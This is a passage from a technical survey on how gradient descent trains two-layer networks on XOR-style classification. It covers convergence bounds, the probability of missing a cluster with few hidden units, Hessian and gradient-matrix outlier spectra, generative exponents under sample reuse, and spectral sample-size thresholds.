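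Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *Neuron Block Dynamics for XOR Classification with Zero-Margin*, solve this problem for the same network, loss and initialisation, again with fresh batches and joint training of both layers. They use a width polynomial in d, batches of at least d/θ samples, and a step size of order θ. With high probability, the expected loss is at most of order 1/√(log log d) after about (log d)^(C+1) steps. Training again uses a total of d samples times a power of log d.

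This bound on the loss decreases very slowly with d. At d = 10,000, 1/√(log log d) is 0.67, and even at d = 10¹⁰⁰ it is 0.43, before multiplying by an unspecified constant. A more informative corollary shows that, for any fixed ε between 0 and 1, the trained network correctly classifies a new point with |x₁| and |x₂| both above ε, with probability tending to one as d grows. This condition excludes about 15% of the data for ε = 0.1 and about 1.6% for ε = 0.01. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the overall classification error tends to zero.

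For Gaussian inputs, the first phase works as before, but more slowly. The early growth rate is the rate for random signs multiplied by 2/π, the eigenvalue of the label-weighted covariance, which gives √2/π^1.5, or about 0.25. At d = 10,000, a typical unit's signal takes a time of about 18 to reach order one, compared with 12 for random signs.

After that, individual units become harder to follow. A random-sign point lies on one of the two XOR axes, so it involves either the signal or the opposing part of a unit. A Gaussian point generally involves both, and once the signal is comparable to the orthogonal part, different units grow at different rates. Braun and Imaizumi therefore track averages over four *blocks* of units, grouped by the sign of the output weight and the initial direction of the signal. The *mass* of a block is the average of |a|s over its units.

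Symmetry keeps the four masses nearly equal during the first phase. To show this, Braun and Imaizumi compare the real units with imaginary ones that follow the expected gradient for a network with zero output. The imaginary units evolve independently, and a rotation that maps one XOR direction to another turns the distribution of one block into that of the other. All four blocks therefore have the same expected mass. With enough units per block, the actual averages are close to this value, and their relative differences are smaller than a power of 1/log d.

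Glasgow's second phase can start with unequal margins, because the loss later evens them out. Here the blocks are already balanced when the second phase begins, which rules out the unequal margins that Glasgow saw as the obstacle. If all four masses equal A and the other parts of the weights are negligible, the network is approximately

A (|x₁ − x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|)/√2.

Multiplying this by the correct label gives √2 A times the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, so the network's confidence is proportional to the distance from the boundary. Increasing A raises this confidence everywhere except on the boundary. A direct calculation shows that when A is large, this idealised network has an expected loss of about 1.9/A, nearly all of it from points close to the boundary.

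Braun and Imaizumi then show that A keeps growing, using an average of the loss slope over all inputs, weighted by the output of a unit that points along one of the four directions. This *average margin* sets the growth rate of A. They use an average because some points always have a margin close to zero, so an argument based on the worst-classified point fails. The average margin falls as the network's predictions become more confident, but the proof needs only that it stays above a constant times 1/A³. This lower bound is cautious, since the same direct calculation for the idealised network gives a slower decline, of order 1/A². At either rate, A grows without limit, and the proof follows it until it reaches order log log d.

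The two theorems compare as follows:

| | Glasgow | Braun and Imaizumi |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Random signs | Standard Gaussian |
| Distance from the boundary | 1 for every point | Arbitrarily small |
| Early growth rate of the signal | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Bound on the expected loss | A negative power of log d | Order 1/√(log log d) |
| What balances the four directions | Larger slopes at weaker clusters | Symmetry between blocks of units |

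Braun and Imaizumi also trained a network of 400 units on Gaussian data with d = 600. The weights gathered along the four predicted directions, the block masses grew at similar rates, and the remaining errors lay very close to the boundary. But this run does not test the sample requirement. They list a step size of 0.01 and 82,000 samples, which the notation suggests is the size of one batch. At a growth rate of 0.25, a typical signal would take over 1,000 steps to reach order one. Those steps would use about 100 million samples, far more than d² = 360,000.

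In further simulations, training still worked with other input distributions that were symmetric with respect to the four directions. With unequal variances, the network learned the boundary, but its weights evolved less regularly. Flipping 5% of the labels clearly reduced test performance but shifted the learned boundary only slightly.

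## Why do some runs miss a cluster, and how do spikes reveal it?

Glasgow's network gets wider as d grows, so each of the four cluster centres attracts at least a tenth of the hidden units. A network with only a few hidden units can have none pointing at one of the centres, and further training does not fix this. For the XOR mixture, a small system of equations gives the probability of this failure. The number of spikes in a small matrix shows how many clusters a given run has found.

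### A closed system for a few inner products

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, analyse a ReLU network with a fixed number N of hidden units and no offsets. SGD trains both layers at once on the XOR mixture, using one fresh sample per step. The cluster centres have length 1, so an SNR of r² means a noise variance of 1/r². The loss is the logistic loss plus a penalty on large weights. This penalty shrinks every weight by a fraction ηβ at each step, where η is the step size and β is the penalty strength.

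The network has Nd + N weights, but its behaviour on the mixture depends on far fewer numbers. A data point x affects the output only through the N inner products wᵢ·x. Within the cluster centred at θ, these are jointly Gaussian with means wᵢ·θ and covariances wᵢ·wⱼ/r². The following *summary statistics* therefore determine the distribution of the network's outputs and errors:

- the output weights aᵢ,
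- the overlaps pᵢ = wᵢ·μ and qᵢ = wᵢ·ν,
- the inner products Rᵢⱼ between the parts of wᵢ and wⱼ that lie outside the plane of the centres.

There are 22 of them for N = 4 and 270 for N = 20, compared with 20,020 weights in the N = 20 network when d = 1,000.

The average change of each statistic in one step also depends only on the statistics. If η is of order 1/d, one unit of time (1/η steps) contains about d steps, and their random fluctuations average out. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD* proves that, as d grows, the statistics then follow a closed system of ordinary differential equations called the *effective dynamics*. Refinetti and colleagues' equations for the squared loss are of the same kind.

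With a step size much smaller than 1/d, the equations are those of gradient descent on the expected loss. With a step size proportional to 1/d, they gain a correction. Each step adds sampling noise to the irrelevant part of the weights, and over one unit of time this noise increases Rᵢᵢ by

ηd · aᵢ²/r² · (average squared error on the points where unit i is active, counting the other points as zero).

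The correction makes the irrelevant part of the weights longer, but it becomes negligible when the SNR is large.

### Where each unit goes

At high SNR, nearly all points in a cluster behave like its centre, and the equations become simple. Let s be the size of the loss slope at a centre, 1/(1 + exp(γ)), where γ is the margin there. For a unit with output weight a and overlaps p and q,

d|p|/dt = ¼ s a − β|p|,

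d|q|/dt = −¼ s′ a − β|q|,

da/dt = ¼ (s|p| − s′|q|) − βa.

Here s is the slope at whichever of μ and −μ is on the unit's side, and s′ is the slope at whichever of ν and −ν is on that side. As in the second section, a unit with positive a turns towards μ or −μ, and a unit with negative a turns towards ν or −ν.

The output weight a never changes sign in these equations. The quantity a² − p² − q² shrinks like exp(−2βt) but stays positive if it starts positive, which it does because p and q are close to zero at initialisation and a is not. Since a² is always larger than p² + q², a cannot pass through zero. Where a unit ends up therefore depends on two random signs. The sign of the output weight determines the axis, and the sign of the initial overlap determines which end of that axis the unit reaches.

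The units grow only if the penalty is weak enough. At the start every slope is ½, so a and the growing overlap reinforce each other at rate 1/8, while the penalty shrinks both at rate β. All weights decay to zero if β is above 1/8, but if it is below 1/8, every unit ends up pointing at one of the four centres, with probability 1 over the random start.

At such an endpoint, a and the surviving overlap have the same size, and the equation for the overlap reduces to s = 4β. Each centre that has at least one unit therefore has the margin

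γ = log((1 − 4β)/(4β)).

For β = 0.01 the margin is about 3.2, so the network gives the correct label a probability of 96%. The squared output weights of the units at one centre add up to γ, but this total can be split among the units in many ways, so the endpoints form continuous families. At a centre with no units, the margin is zero and the network gives each label a probability of one half.

More training does not fix a missed cluster. Suppose no unit points at −μ. Then all the units with positive output weights point at μ, and they are inactive on almost the whole cluster at −μ. At r² = 10, noise moves only about 0.08% of that cluster's points far enough to activate these units, and those points push the units further towards μ. The other units have negative output weights, so points from the missed cluster can only push them away.

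### The odds of covering all four clusters

Each unit picks one of the four centres independently with probability ¼. Four units cover all four centres with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32, or about 9%. A network with the minimum width thus usually fails, although its weights could represent a good classifier. For general N, the probability of success is

1 − 4(3/4)ᴺ + 6(1/2)ᴺ − 4(1/4)ᴺ.

| Hidden units N | All four clusters | Exactly three | Two or one |
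|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9.4% | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 62% | 35% | 2.3% |
| 12 | 87% | 12% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 98.7% | 1.3% | 0.0006% |

The failure probability falls exponentially with N because a given cluster goes without a unit only if all N units end up at the other three, which has probability (3/4)ᴺ. Each additional unit multiplies the risk of missing at least one cluster by about ¾, so 21 units bring it below 1% and 53 bring it below one in a million. For any fixed N, the risk does not shrink as d grows or as the network sees more data.

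This explains why, in the simulations of Refinetti and colleagues, extra units made runs succeed more often but did not lower the final error. The extra units increase the chance that at least one unit starts with the right pair of signs, but they do not represent anything new. Ben Arous and colleagues describe this as a provable instance of the *lottery ticket hypothesis* of Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin, which holds that large networks train well because they are likely to contain a small subnetwork with lucky initial weights.

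### How the start is idealised

These odds treat each initial overlap as infinitesimally positive or negative. Real overlaps are about 1/√d in size, so at a finite SNR each unit starts close to the saddle described in the second section. The initial growth rate of p, leaving out the penalty, is approximately

a r/(4√(2π) ‖w‖).

For a = 1, ‖w‖ = 1 and r² = 10, this is about 0.3. At d = 1,000, a typical overlap takes a time of about 7 to grow large enough that one of the clusters at μ and −μ activates the unit clearly more often than the other. With η = 1/d, that is about 7,000 samples.

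Noise also matters at this stage. If η is proportional to 1/d, one unit of time adds random fluctuations of order 1/√d to the overlap, as large as the overlap itself. *Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) shows that, in this regime, the overlap multiplied by √d follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process near a fixed point, which combines a linear drift with random noise. If the information exponent is 3 or more, the drift always pulls the overlap back. If the exponent is 2, as it is for XOR, the drift can pull the overlap back or push it away. In phase retrieval, where the learner must recover a hidden direction from measurements that hide the sign of the projection, the step size and noise level determine whether the fixed point attracts or repels. The result does not cover the two-layer XOR network, but it suggests that a step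 size at the critical scale could affect whether the units escape, as well as how cleanly they align later.

### Two outliers in each first-layer block

We can also study the same training run through the Hessian. Levent Sagun, Léon Bottou and Yann LeCun observed that most eigenvalues of a trained network's Hessian lie close to zero, with a few outliers that depend on the data. Guy Gur-Ari, Daniel Roberts and Ethan Dyer later observed that gradient descent quickly moves into the space spanned by the outliers' eigenvectors and stays there. Ben Arous and colleagues prove a version of both observations for the XOR mixture.

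The theorem covers the Hessian and the *gradient matrix*, which is the average of g gᵀ, where g is the gradient of the loss on one data point. Both matrices are large, with one row and column per weight, so the theorem describes them block by block. The d incoming weights of each hidden unit form a d by d block, and the N output weights form an N by N block.

On one data point with true label y (now 0 or 1) and predicted probability ŷ, the block for unit i is zero if the unit is inactive. If it is active, the block is

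- aᵢ² ŷ(1 − ŷ) xxᵀ in the Hessian,
- aᵢ² (y − ŷ)² xxᵀ in the gradient matrix.

When the SNR is large, averaging over the data gives approximately a weighted sum of the matrices θθᵀ over the four centres θ. Opposite centres give the same matrix, because (−μ)(−μ)ᵀ = μμᵀ, so the four clusters produce two outlier eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors lie in the plane of the centres. The remaining eigenvalues are smaller by a factor of order 1/r².

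The formulas produce these two outliers even at random weights, so the outliers don't show that the network has learned anything. While the output is close to zero, both ŷ(1 − ŷ) and (y − ŷ)² are about ¼ for either label. Each block is then aᵢ²/8 times the ordinary second-moment matrix of the half of the data on which the unit is active. The outliers come from the mixture's extra variance in the plane of the centres, which the first section showed how to find without labels. On isotropic Gaussian inputs, the expected block at this stage would be a multiple of the identity, with no outliers.

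The labels are missing from the Hessian because of the ReLU's kink. As described in the second section, the label-weighted covariance enters a unit's gradient through the points close to the kink. In a finite sample, no point lies exactly at the kink, so the computed Hessian leaves out the curvature that the kink contributes.

By the theorem, after a start-up period in training, each unit's weight vector lies almost entirely in the span of the top two eigenvectors of its own block, for both matrices. To leading order, only the penalty removes the irrelevant part of the weights, whose squared length falls like exp(−2βt). With β = 0.01 and η = 1/d, this squared length takes about 115 samples per dimension to fall to a tenth of its initial value.

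### One emerging outlier per cluster in the second layer

In the second layer, the outliers do depend on what the network has learned. Write h(θ) for the vector of the N hidden-layer outputs at the centre θ. At high SNR, the block for the output weights is approximately

- ¼ Σ s(1 − s) h(θ)h(θ)ᵀ in the Hessian,
- ¼ Σ s² h(θ)h(θ)ᵀ in the gradient matrix,

where the sum runs over the four centres and s is the loss slope at θ.

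At the start of training, the entries of h(θ) are of order 1/√d, so these terms are too small to stand out from the noise. The vectors grow as units turn towards the centres. At the end of a successful run, each unit is active at only one centre, so no two of h(μ), h(−μ), h(ν) and h(−ν) are nonzero in the same entry. They are therefore orthogonal, and each one produces its own outlier. For β = 0.01, the zero-noise equations give all four outliers the same value, about 0.031 in the Hessian and 0.0013 in the gradient matrix.

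If training misses the cluster at θ, h(θ) stays close to zero and its outlier never appears, even though the loss slope at θ remains high. The number of outliers therefore equals the number of clusters that have a unit. The first-layer blocks still have two outliers each, because a unit that points along one axis is also active on part of the data from the other, so their outlier count does not reveal the missed cluster.

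Ben Arous and colleagues simulated a network with 20 hidden units at d = 1,000 and an SNR of 10. At the start, one eigenvalue in the second-layer blocks stood apart from the rest, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so have a positive average. A direct calculation for the Hessian shows that this eigenvalue is about ten times as large as the other 19. During training, four outliers separated from the rest in both matrices. They compare this to the BBP transition, except that here the data stay the same and the signal grows because the weights change.

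They also started runs from weights that lead to poor classifiers. Depending on the run, the network learned to recognise one, two, three or four of the clusters, and the gradient matrix developed the same number of outliers. Random initialisation would hardly ever produce the one-cluster case in a network of this size, because the probability that all 20 units end up with the same centre is about 4 in a trillion.

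The weights align with the outlier eigenvectors in the failed runs too. At every endpoint, the vector of output weights equals

h(μ) + h(−μ) − h(ν) − h(−ν),

so it lies in the span of the outlier eigenvectors whether that span has four dimensions or only one. Strong alignment between the weights and the top eigenvectors is therefore not evidence that training has succeeded.

The count of outliers is more informative, and Ben Arous and colleagues suggest that it could lead to a stopping rule. Someone who knows that the data have four clusters could check whether the second layer has four outliers and, if not, restart training or use a wider network. The check takes little compute because the matrix is only N by N. But in this problem, the error on new data would often reveal the failure too. At an SNR of 10, the best classifier is wrong on only 2.5% of points, and guessing on one of the four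 clusters adds about 12 percentage points to that. The count would be most useful at a low SNR, where a high error could be due to either overlapping clusters or a missing one. However, the outliers are also hardest to distinguish from the noise at a low SNR, and the theorem does not cover that case.

### What the alignment theorem assumes

The theorem holds for a fixed width, a penalty strength β between 0 and 1/8, and a step size of order at most 1/d. The SNR and the number of test samples per dimension must each exceed an unspecified constant. The alignment holds up to an error of order 1/r, plus a term that a long enough start-up period makes as small as desired. The simulation uses r² = 10, where 1/r is about 0.32, so it shows the effect at an SNR where the theorem guarantees little.

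Both matrices are computed from test data that the training run never uses, so the weights are independent of the samples in the matrices. At any fixed weights, the probability that a sample matrix is far from its expected value shrinks exponentially in d, provided there are enough test samples per dimension. This is fast enough that, with high probability, both matrices stay close to their expected values at every step of the run. In simulations, matrices computed from the training samples showed the same pattern. Ben Arous and colleagues can prove this for a single-layer network on linearly separable clusters, using slightly more data, but not for XOR, where the ReLU's kink complicates the argument. That proof assumes the network sees each training sample only once, so it doesn't cover training that reuses samples.

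The theorem's timing is harder to accept as stated. It gives a start-up period that does not grow with d, even for random initial weights and a fixed SNR. But the overlaps then start at about 1/√d, and at the growth rate above, they need a time of order log d to reach a constant size. In the limiting equations they start at exactly zero, and the symmetry between μ and −μ keeps them there. The proof avoids this by comparing the run with the zero-noise equations, in which every overlap starts on one side of zero and gets a push of constant size. That comparison fails at zero overlap, where the zero-noise push jumps from one sign to the other but the push at a finite SNR does not. This objection is an inference from the published equations, and it affects only the length of the start-up period, not the description of the endpoints.

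### Exact spectra at any signal strength

The results above rely on a large SNR and many samples per dimension, which make the matrices small perturbations of simpler ones. Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025), in *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, remove both restrictions. They let n and d grow with any fixed ratio and allow any fixed SNR, again with matrices from test data. Each block has the form

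(1/n) Σ D_ℓ x_ℓx_ℓᵀ,

where the weight D_ℓ depends on the data point x_ℓ only through its label and its inner products with the network's weight vectors. The difficulty is that the weights D_ℓ depend on the same data points that they multiply.

They prove that the bulk nevertheless has the shape it would have if the weights D_ℓ were independent of the data, which is a Marchenko–Pastur law modified by the distribution of these weights. The positions of the outliers solve a small system of equations. The bulk and the outlier positions depend on the network only through the inner products among its weight vectors and the cluster centres. The effective dynamics track the same kind of summary statistics, so one can follow the spectrum along a training run without simulating a high-dimensional network.

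In the first-layer block of an XOR network at the start of training, for example, when the output is close to zero, the weight is aᵢ²/4 on the half of the points where the unit is active and zero on the rest. The block therefore behaves like the covariance of n/2 points. With n/2 in place of n in the threshold from the first section, its two outliers lie outside the bulk when r² > 2√(2d/n). For n = 4d, r² must exceed about 1.4, compared with 1 for the covariance of all the points.

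*Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models* gives explicit SNR thresholds for outliers in multi-class logistic regression, a single-layer model with one weight vector per class. For any given weights, outliers exist above a certain SNR. The setting includes classes that no linear classifier can separate, so outliers can appear even when the model cannot solve the task. At initialisation, the threshold depends on the choice of uninformative weights.

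The Hessian and the gradient matrix can also have very different spectra. If all weights are zero and there are ten classes, the model gives every class a probability of 0.1. In the Hessian block for one class, every data point then has weight 0.09. In the corresponding block of the gradient matrix, points from that class have weight 0.81 and all others have weight 0.01, so that class dominates the block.

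According to the paper, over the first εn steps of training, with ε small, the bulk does not change to first order in ε, but the outliers change immediately. With k clusters, an outlier that initially has multiplicity k splits. One eigenvalue rises, and its eigenvector correlates with the mean of the block's own class. The other k − 1 eigenvalues fall, and their eigenvectors are anti-correlated with that mean.

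The general theorem also applies to two-layer networks, but it gives the outliers as solutions of equations that still need to be solved along the effective dynamics. Ben Arous and colleagues warn that drawing concrete conclusions from such equations can be very complicated, so they worked out logistic regression first.

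## How much data does gradient descent need when it reuses the same samples?

Glasgow's total of d samples times a power of log d includes a new batch for every step. If gradient descent could reuse the same samples at every step, taking more steps would not require more data, and a fixed multiple of d samples might be enough. The question would then be how large the ratio n/d has to be.

### The trace that a sample leaves in the weights

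In fresh-sample training, a hidden unit's input w·x depends on a point's relevant coordinates only through the part of w that lies in the relevant plane. When samples are reused, the input also depends on those coordinates through the point's label, because a gradient step adds a term of about (d/n)yᵢ to w·xᵢ for each training point, as the fourth section described. When n grows in proportion to d, this term and the noise from the other n − 1 points both stay constant in size.

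Dandi, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks*, call this effect "hidden progress" because w may overlap with the hidden directions no more than it did at the start. At the second step, the slope σ′(w·xᵢ) varies with yᵢ, so the gradient contains averages of the form E[F(y)z], where F is a nonlinear function of the label. Such an average can be nonzero even when E[yz] is zero. Moniri and Hassani's result for reused batches in wide networks uses the same mechanism, which Dandi and colleagues had proved for a fixed number of hidden units.

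Their theorem holds for any fixed ratio n/d. With a suitable activation and step size, two steps on the same batch give the weights a lasting overlap with every direction z for which some polynomial F makes E[F(y)z] nonzero. They tested this with a single ReLU unit, d = 5,000, n = 3d and the cubic target z³ − 3z. Two steps on a reused batch found the hidden direction, but fresh batches of the same size did not. With the even target z⁴ − 6z² + 3, both procedures failed.

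Reusing samples doesn't help with XOR either, as the fourth section showed for two steps in wide networks. Dandi and colleagues had earlier proved a more general result, for any fixed number of steps. The weights learn none of the relevant directions if reversing the sign of any one of them, combined with some rotation or reflection of the other coordinates, leaves the target unchanged. XOR meets this condition because reversing the sign of either XOR axis alone leaves the target unchanged, as does reversing the signs of z₁ and z₂ together.

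Dandi and colleagues also argue that fresh and reused samples may differ less sharply in practice. Real data sets contain many near-duplicates, so even a single pass could behave like training with reuse.

### The generative exponent

Reuse effectively lets gradient descent transform the labels, so the information exponent no longer measures how hard a target is. The measure that replaces it is the *generative exponent*, which comes from Damian, Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Gaussian Single-Index Models*. It is the lowest degree at which a polynomial of the hidden coordinate correlates with some function of the label, when one may choose that function freely. *Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* (2026) states it for a single hidden direction as the smallest k ≥ 1 for which

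E[ζₖ(y)²] > 0, where ζₖ(y) is the average of the k-th Hermite polynomial of z given the label y.

The generative exponent can't exceed the information exponent, because leaving the label alone is one of the permitted choices.

| Target | Information exponent | Generative exponent |
|---|---|---|
| z³ − 3z | 3 | 1 |
| z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | 4 | 2 |
| z² exp(−z²) | 4 | 4 |
| sign(z₁z₂) | 2 | 2 |

*Can Neural Networks Achieve Optimal Computational-statistical Tradeoff?* gives z² exp(−z²) as an example with exponent 4. For XOR, the exponent stays at 2 because transforming a two-valued label doesn't lower it, as explained in the second section.

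Troiani and colleagues recount that, for a single hidden direction and a generative exponent k, algorithms that use averages of arbitrary functions of x and y need at least about d^(k/2) samples, or d if k is 1. When k is 2, learning is therefore possible with a number of samples proportional to d. According to *A Noise Sensitivity Exponent Controls Large Statistical-to-Computational Gaps* (2026), when k is above 2 there is a gap between what the data determine and what efficient algorithms can extract, and heavy label noise can create large gaps even for easier targets.

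Reuse therefore can't give XOR a first-order signal. The weights still have to escape the saddle, which takes time of order log d, and reuse can at most remove the logarithmic factors from the sample count. Montanari and Wang cite a 2025 proof by Bohan Zhang and colleagues that networks trained one layer at a time learn generic targets with exponent 2 from d samples, up to logarithmic factors. Troiani and colleagues leave open whether gradient descent can succeed with the smallest multiple of d samples that suffices for the best gradient-type method.

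### A first stage that fits noise

Montanari and Wang study this multiple by training only the hidden weights, using gradient descent on the full sample, while keeping the output weights and offsets fixed. The number of hidden units N stays fixed as n and d grow, with n/d approaching a constant δ. Each weight vector starts as a random vector of length 1.

Their analysis divides training into two stages. In the first, which lasts any fixed number of steps, the weights pick up the easy directions but none of the hard ones (see the second section). The analysis tracks this stage exactly using *dynamical mean-field theory*. This theory replaces the inputs that the hidden units receive from a typical training point, over all the steps so far, with a random process whose complexity does not depend on n or d. When all relevant directions are hard, as in XOR, this process depends on the point's relevant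 coordinates only through its label, and the rest of the process is independent noise.

The training loss can still fall during this stage, because each point's contribution to the weights pushes the network's output on that point towards its label. The network therefore fits accidental features of the sample, even when the labels contain no errors, as in all the experiments described below.

In the second stage, the gradient has become small, and the curvature of the loss mainly determines how the weights move. The weights differ from their limiting description by random amounts of order 1/√d. If the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue whose eigenvector overlaps with the hard directions, gradient descent amplifies the deviation along that eigenvector exponentially, so it should reach a constant size after about log d steps. This is the saddle escape described in earlier sections, except that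 the curvature now comes from a finite sample, whose noise can hide the useful direction.

### The negative outlier

For one hidden unit with weights w and offset b, the relevant block of the Hessian is, up to a positive factor,

H = (1/n) Σ Gᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ, with Gᵢ = ℓ′(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)) σ″(w·xᵢ + b),

where ℓ′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the network's output. The weight Gᵢ of a data point can be positive or negative. Montanari and Wang prove that for a convex loss and many hidden units, these blocks determine the smallest eigenvalue of the whole Hessian up to an error of order 1/N. If the network has a single unit, Gᵢ gains a second term, the curvature of the loss times the squared slope of the activation.

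Ben Arous and colleagues computed similar matrices from test data. Here the matrix uses the training samples, which the network's weights depend on. The proof handles this dependence by conditioning on the first t steps of training. Those steps determine only a limited number of linear combinations of the inputs, and the rest of the Gaussian data matrix is still as random as a fresh one. The dependence therefore changes only a few eigenvalues, and the bulk of the spectrum looks as if the Gᵢ were independent of the inputs.

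Let α(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ in the bulk, for a number z below all of them. The bulk satisfies

z + 1/α = δ E[G/(δ + Gα)],

where G has the limiting distribution of the weights Gᵢ. The lower edge of the bulk is the largest value of z that this equation gives as α varies over its permitted positive range. Suppose there is one hard direction, and let V be a data point's coordinate along it. An informative outlier then sits at a solution of

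z = δ E[G V²/(δ + Gα)]

that lies below both zero and the bulk's edge. With unlimited data the factor δ/(δ + Gα) tends to 1, and the equation says that z equals E[G V²], the true curvature along the hard direction. At finite δ, the factor accounts for noise from the other d − 1 directions. With several hard directions, a small matrix equation takes the place of this single one.

Subtracting the bulk equation from the outlier equation gives

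δ E[G (V² − 1)/(δ + Gα)] = −1/α.

The left-hand side is zero if G is independent of V², since V² averages 1. An outlier thus requires weights that tend to be negative on points far out along the hard direction. This tendency must be strong enough, because 1/α stays above zero even at its smallest value, which it reaches as z rises to the bulk's edge. A weak dependence between G and V² therefore produces no outlier. This is the same kind of threshold as the BBP transition in the first section.

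Montanari and Wang prove that the transition occurs at a critical ratio δ*(t), which they can compute numerically. Above it, the Hessian after t steps has a negative outlier, and a fixed share of its eigenvector's squared length lies in the hard subspace. Below it, none of the lowest eigenvectors overlaps with the hard subspace in the limit. The trained weights may also produce other outliers on either side of the threshold, but the eigenvectors of those outliers do not overlap with the hard subspace.

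### Thresholds for phase retrieval

Montanari and Wang tested the prediction on noiseless phase retrieval, where the label is y = z² and z is the input's component along a single hidden direction. The direction is hard to find because z and −z have the same label. They trained a network with one hidden unit on the Huber loss, which equals the squared error for small errors and grows linearly for large ones. The unit's activation was either GELU or 9(1 − exp(−t²/9)), which is close to t² near t = 0 and levels off at 9. They ran up to 1,000 steps in dimensions from 1,000 to 4,000, with 60 runs per setting, and counted a run as successful if the cosine between the weights and the hidden direction was at least 0.5.

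| Activation | Predicted n/d at the start | After 10 steps | After many steps | Observed transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 4.35 | 5.85 | 6.05 | about 6 |
| Quadratic-like | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | about 3.6 |

The predictions for many steps are extrapolated from the first few dozen steps. In both cases, the share of successful runs rose from near zero to near one close to the predicted value.

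No method can succeed on this problem below a ratio of 0.5, which a spectral method reaches. The GELU unit needs about 12 times this minimum, and the quadratic-like unit about 7 times. Starting the GELU unit from the best spectral estimate instead of random weights lowered the required ratio by a factor of about five. Wider networks also needed less data. With five GELU units, the transition occurred near n/d = 3.5, but limited computing power left open whether the threshold keeps falling as units are added.

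The predicted threshold rises during training, so the first stage makes the Hessian less informative. This is probably because, as the unit fits the sample, the loss slope on each point depends more on noise and less on the label. At moderate d, log d steps are few, and a run could escape early, while the threshold is still low. Experiments that succeed somewhat below the limiting threshold would therefore not contradict the theory.

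Just above the threshold, the network generalises late. With d = 5,000 and n/d = 17.5, the GELU unit's training loss fell while its test loss stayed near the initial value. Around step 80 the weights turned towards the hidden direction, and the gap between the two losses closed. Both ended at about 0.6, presumably because one GELU unit cannot reproduce a square. This delayed improvement on new data is known as *grokking*. The delay depends on n/d:

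| n/d | When the GELU unit found the direction |
|---|---|
| 5 | Never |
| 10 | Around step 300 |
| 15 | Around step 100 |
| 50 | Quickly, with hardly any gap between training and test loss |

The theory explains this pattern. The gap between the outlier and the bulk shrinks to zero at the threshold, so just above it the useful direction grows only slightly faster than the noise. Far above the threshold, the gap is large, and the network has too much data to overfit much.

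### From a fixed number of steps to log d steps

Montanari and Wang prove that the spectral transition exists and where it occurs, but its role in long training runs is a conjecture. Their proof covers any fixed number of steps, and also the limit of many steps if the limiting process settles down. In that limit, n and d go to infinity first and the number of steps afterwards. An actual run needs about log d steps to escape, and because this number grows with d, the theorem doesn't cover it. The phase-retrieval experiments support the conjecture, and Montanari and Wang list a proof as an open problem.

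The case of a fixed number of units greater than one is also open, unless that number is large, because the blocks for different units interact. The spectral theorems also need the smoothness assumptions from the second section, so they do not cover ReLU units or the labels sign(z₁z₂).

If the conjecture is right, gradient descent on a target with only hard directions amounts to a spectral method. Its outlier equation matches that of a simpler matrix, Σ Ψ(yᵢ, ζᵢ) xᵢxᵢᵀ, which weights each data point by a function Ψ of its label and some independent noise ζᵢ. In *Spectral Estimators for Multi-Index Models*, Kovačević, Zhang and Mondelli (2025) analyze such estimators exactly and ask which weights are best. In a neural network, the activation, loss and step size determine how each data point is weighted, and Montanari and Wang point out that this weighting will generally not be the best one.

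### A worked threshold for XOR

Montanari and Wang compute no threshold for XOR, but one of their special cases is simple enough to work out by hand. The result is an illustrative calculation for an idealised start, not a prediction for ordinary training. Take Gaussian inputs with labels y = sign(z₁z₂); flipping all the labels would only swap the two axes. Let the activation satisfy σ(0) = σ′(0) = 0 and σ″(0) > 0, as the quadratic-like unit above does, and let the initial weights be extremely short. The network's output is then almost zero, and with the squared loss a unit with output weight a follows

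w ← (I + κM̂) w, with M̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢxᵢᵀ,

where κ is the step size times aσ″(0), up to a constant. M̂ is the sample version of the label-weighted covariance. Multiplying by the same matrix again and again is the *power method*, which for positive a turns w towards the eigenvector of M̂ with the largest eigenvalue. The unit finds an XOR axis if that eigenvalue is an informative outlier.

The Hessian at zero is −M̂ times a positive constant, so G = −y, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The bulk equation becomes

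z = −1/α − δα/(δ² − α²).

Let V be the coordinate along the axis (z₁ + z₂)/√2, and write c for 2/π. Given the label, V² averages 1 + cy, so it is about 1.64 in the positive class and 0.36 in the negative class. Substituting this into the subtracted form of the outlier equation gives

cδ²/(δ² − α²) = 1/α, or δ² − α² = cδ²α.

The edge of the bulk is where z is largest as α varies. Setting the derivative of the bulk equation to zero gives

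1/α² = δ(δ² + α²)/(δ² − α²)².

At the threshold, the outlier sits exactly at the edge, so both conditions hold. Replacing δ² − α² by cδ²α in the edge condition yields α² = δ²(c²δ − 1). Putting this back into the outlier condition yields α = (2 − c²δ)/c. Squaring the second expression and equating it with the first leaves

c⁴δ³ − (c² + c⁴)δ² + 4c²δ − 4 = 0.

For c = 2/π, the only real root is δ ≈ 2.93, or about 2,930 samples when d = 1,000. The jump in sign(z₁z₂) causes no difficulty because the two hidden coordinates are independent of the other d − 2, and at zero weights G depends only on the label. The same derivation covers random-sign inputs, where V² is exactly 2 in one class and 0 in the other. This gives c = 1 and lowers the threshold to about 1.30.

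### Equal weights against the best weights

Troiani and colleagues found that the optimal threshold for the Gaussian case is π²/4, or about 2.47, by analysing message passing with a small initial hint. In *Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models*, Defilippis, Dandi and colleagues (2025) obtain the same value for spectral methods that need no hint. They derive it from equations for a linearised form of message passing. They conjecture that the leading eigenvalue behaves as these equations predict, and their simulations support this.

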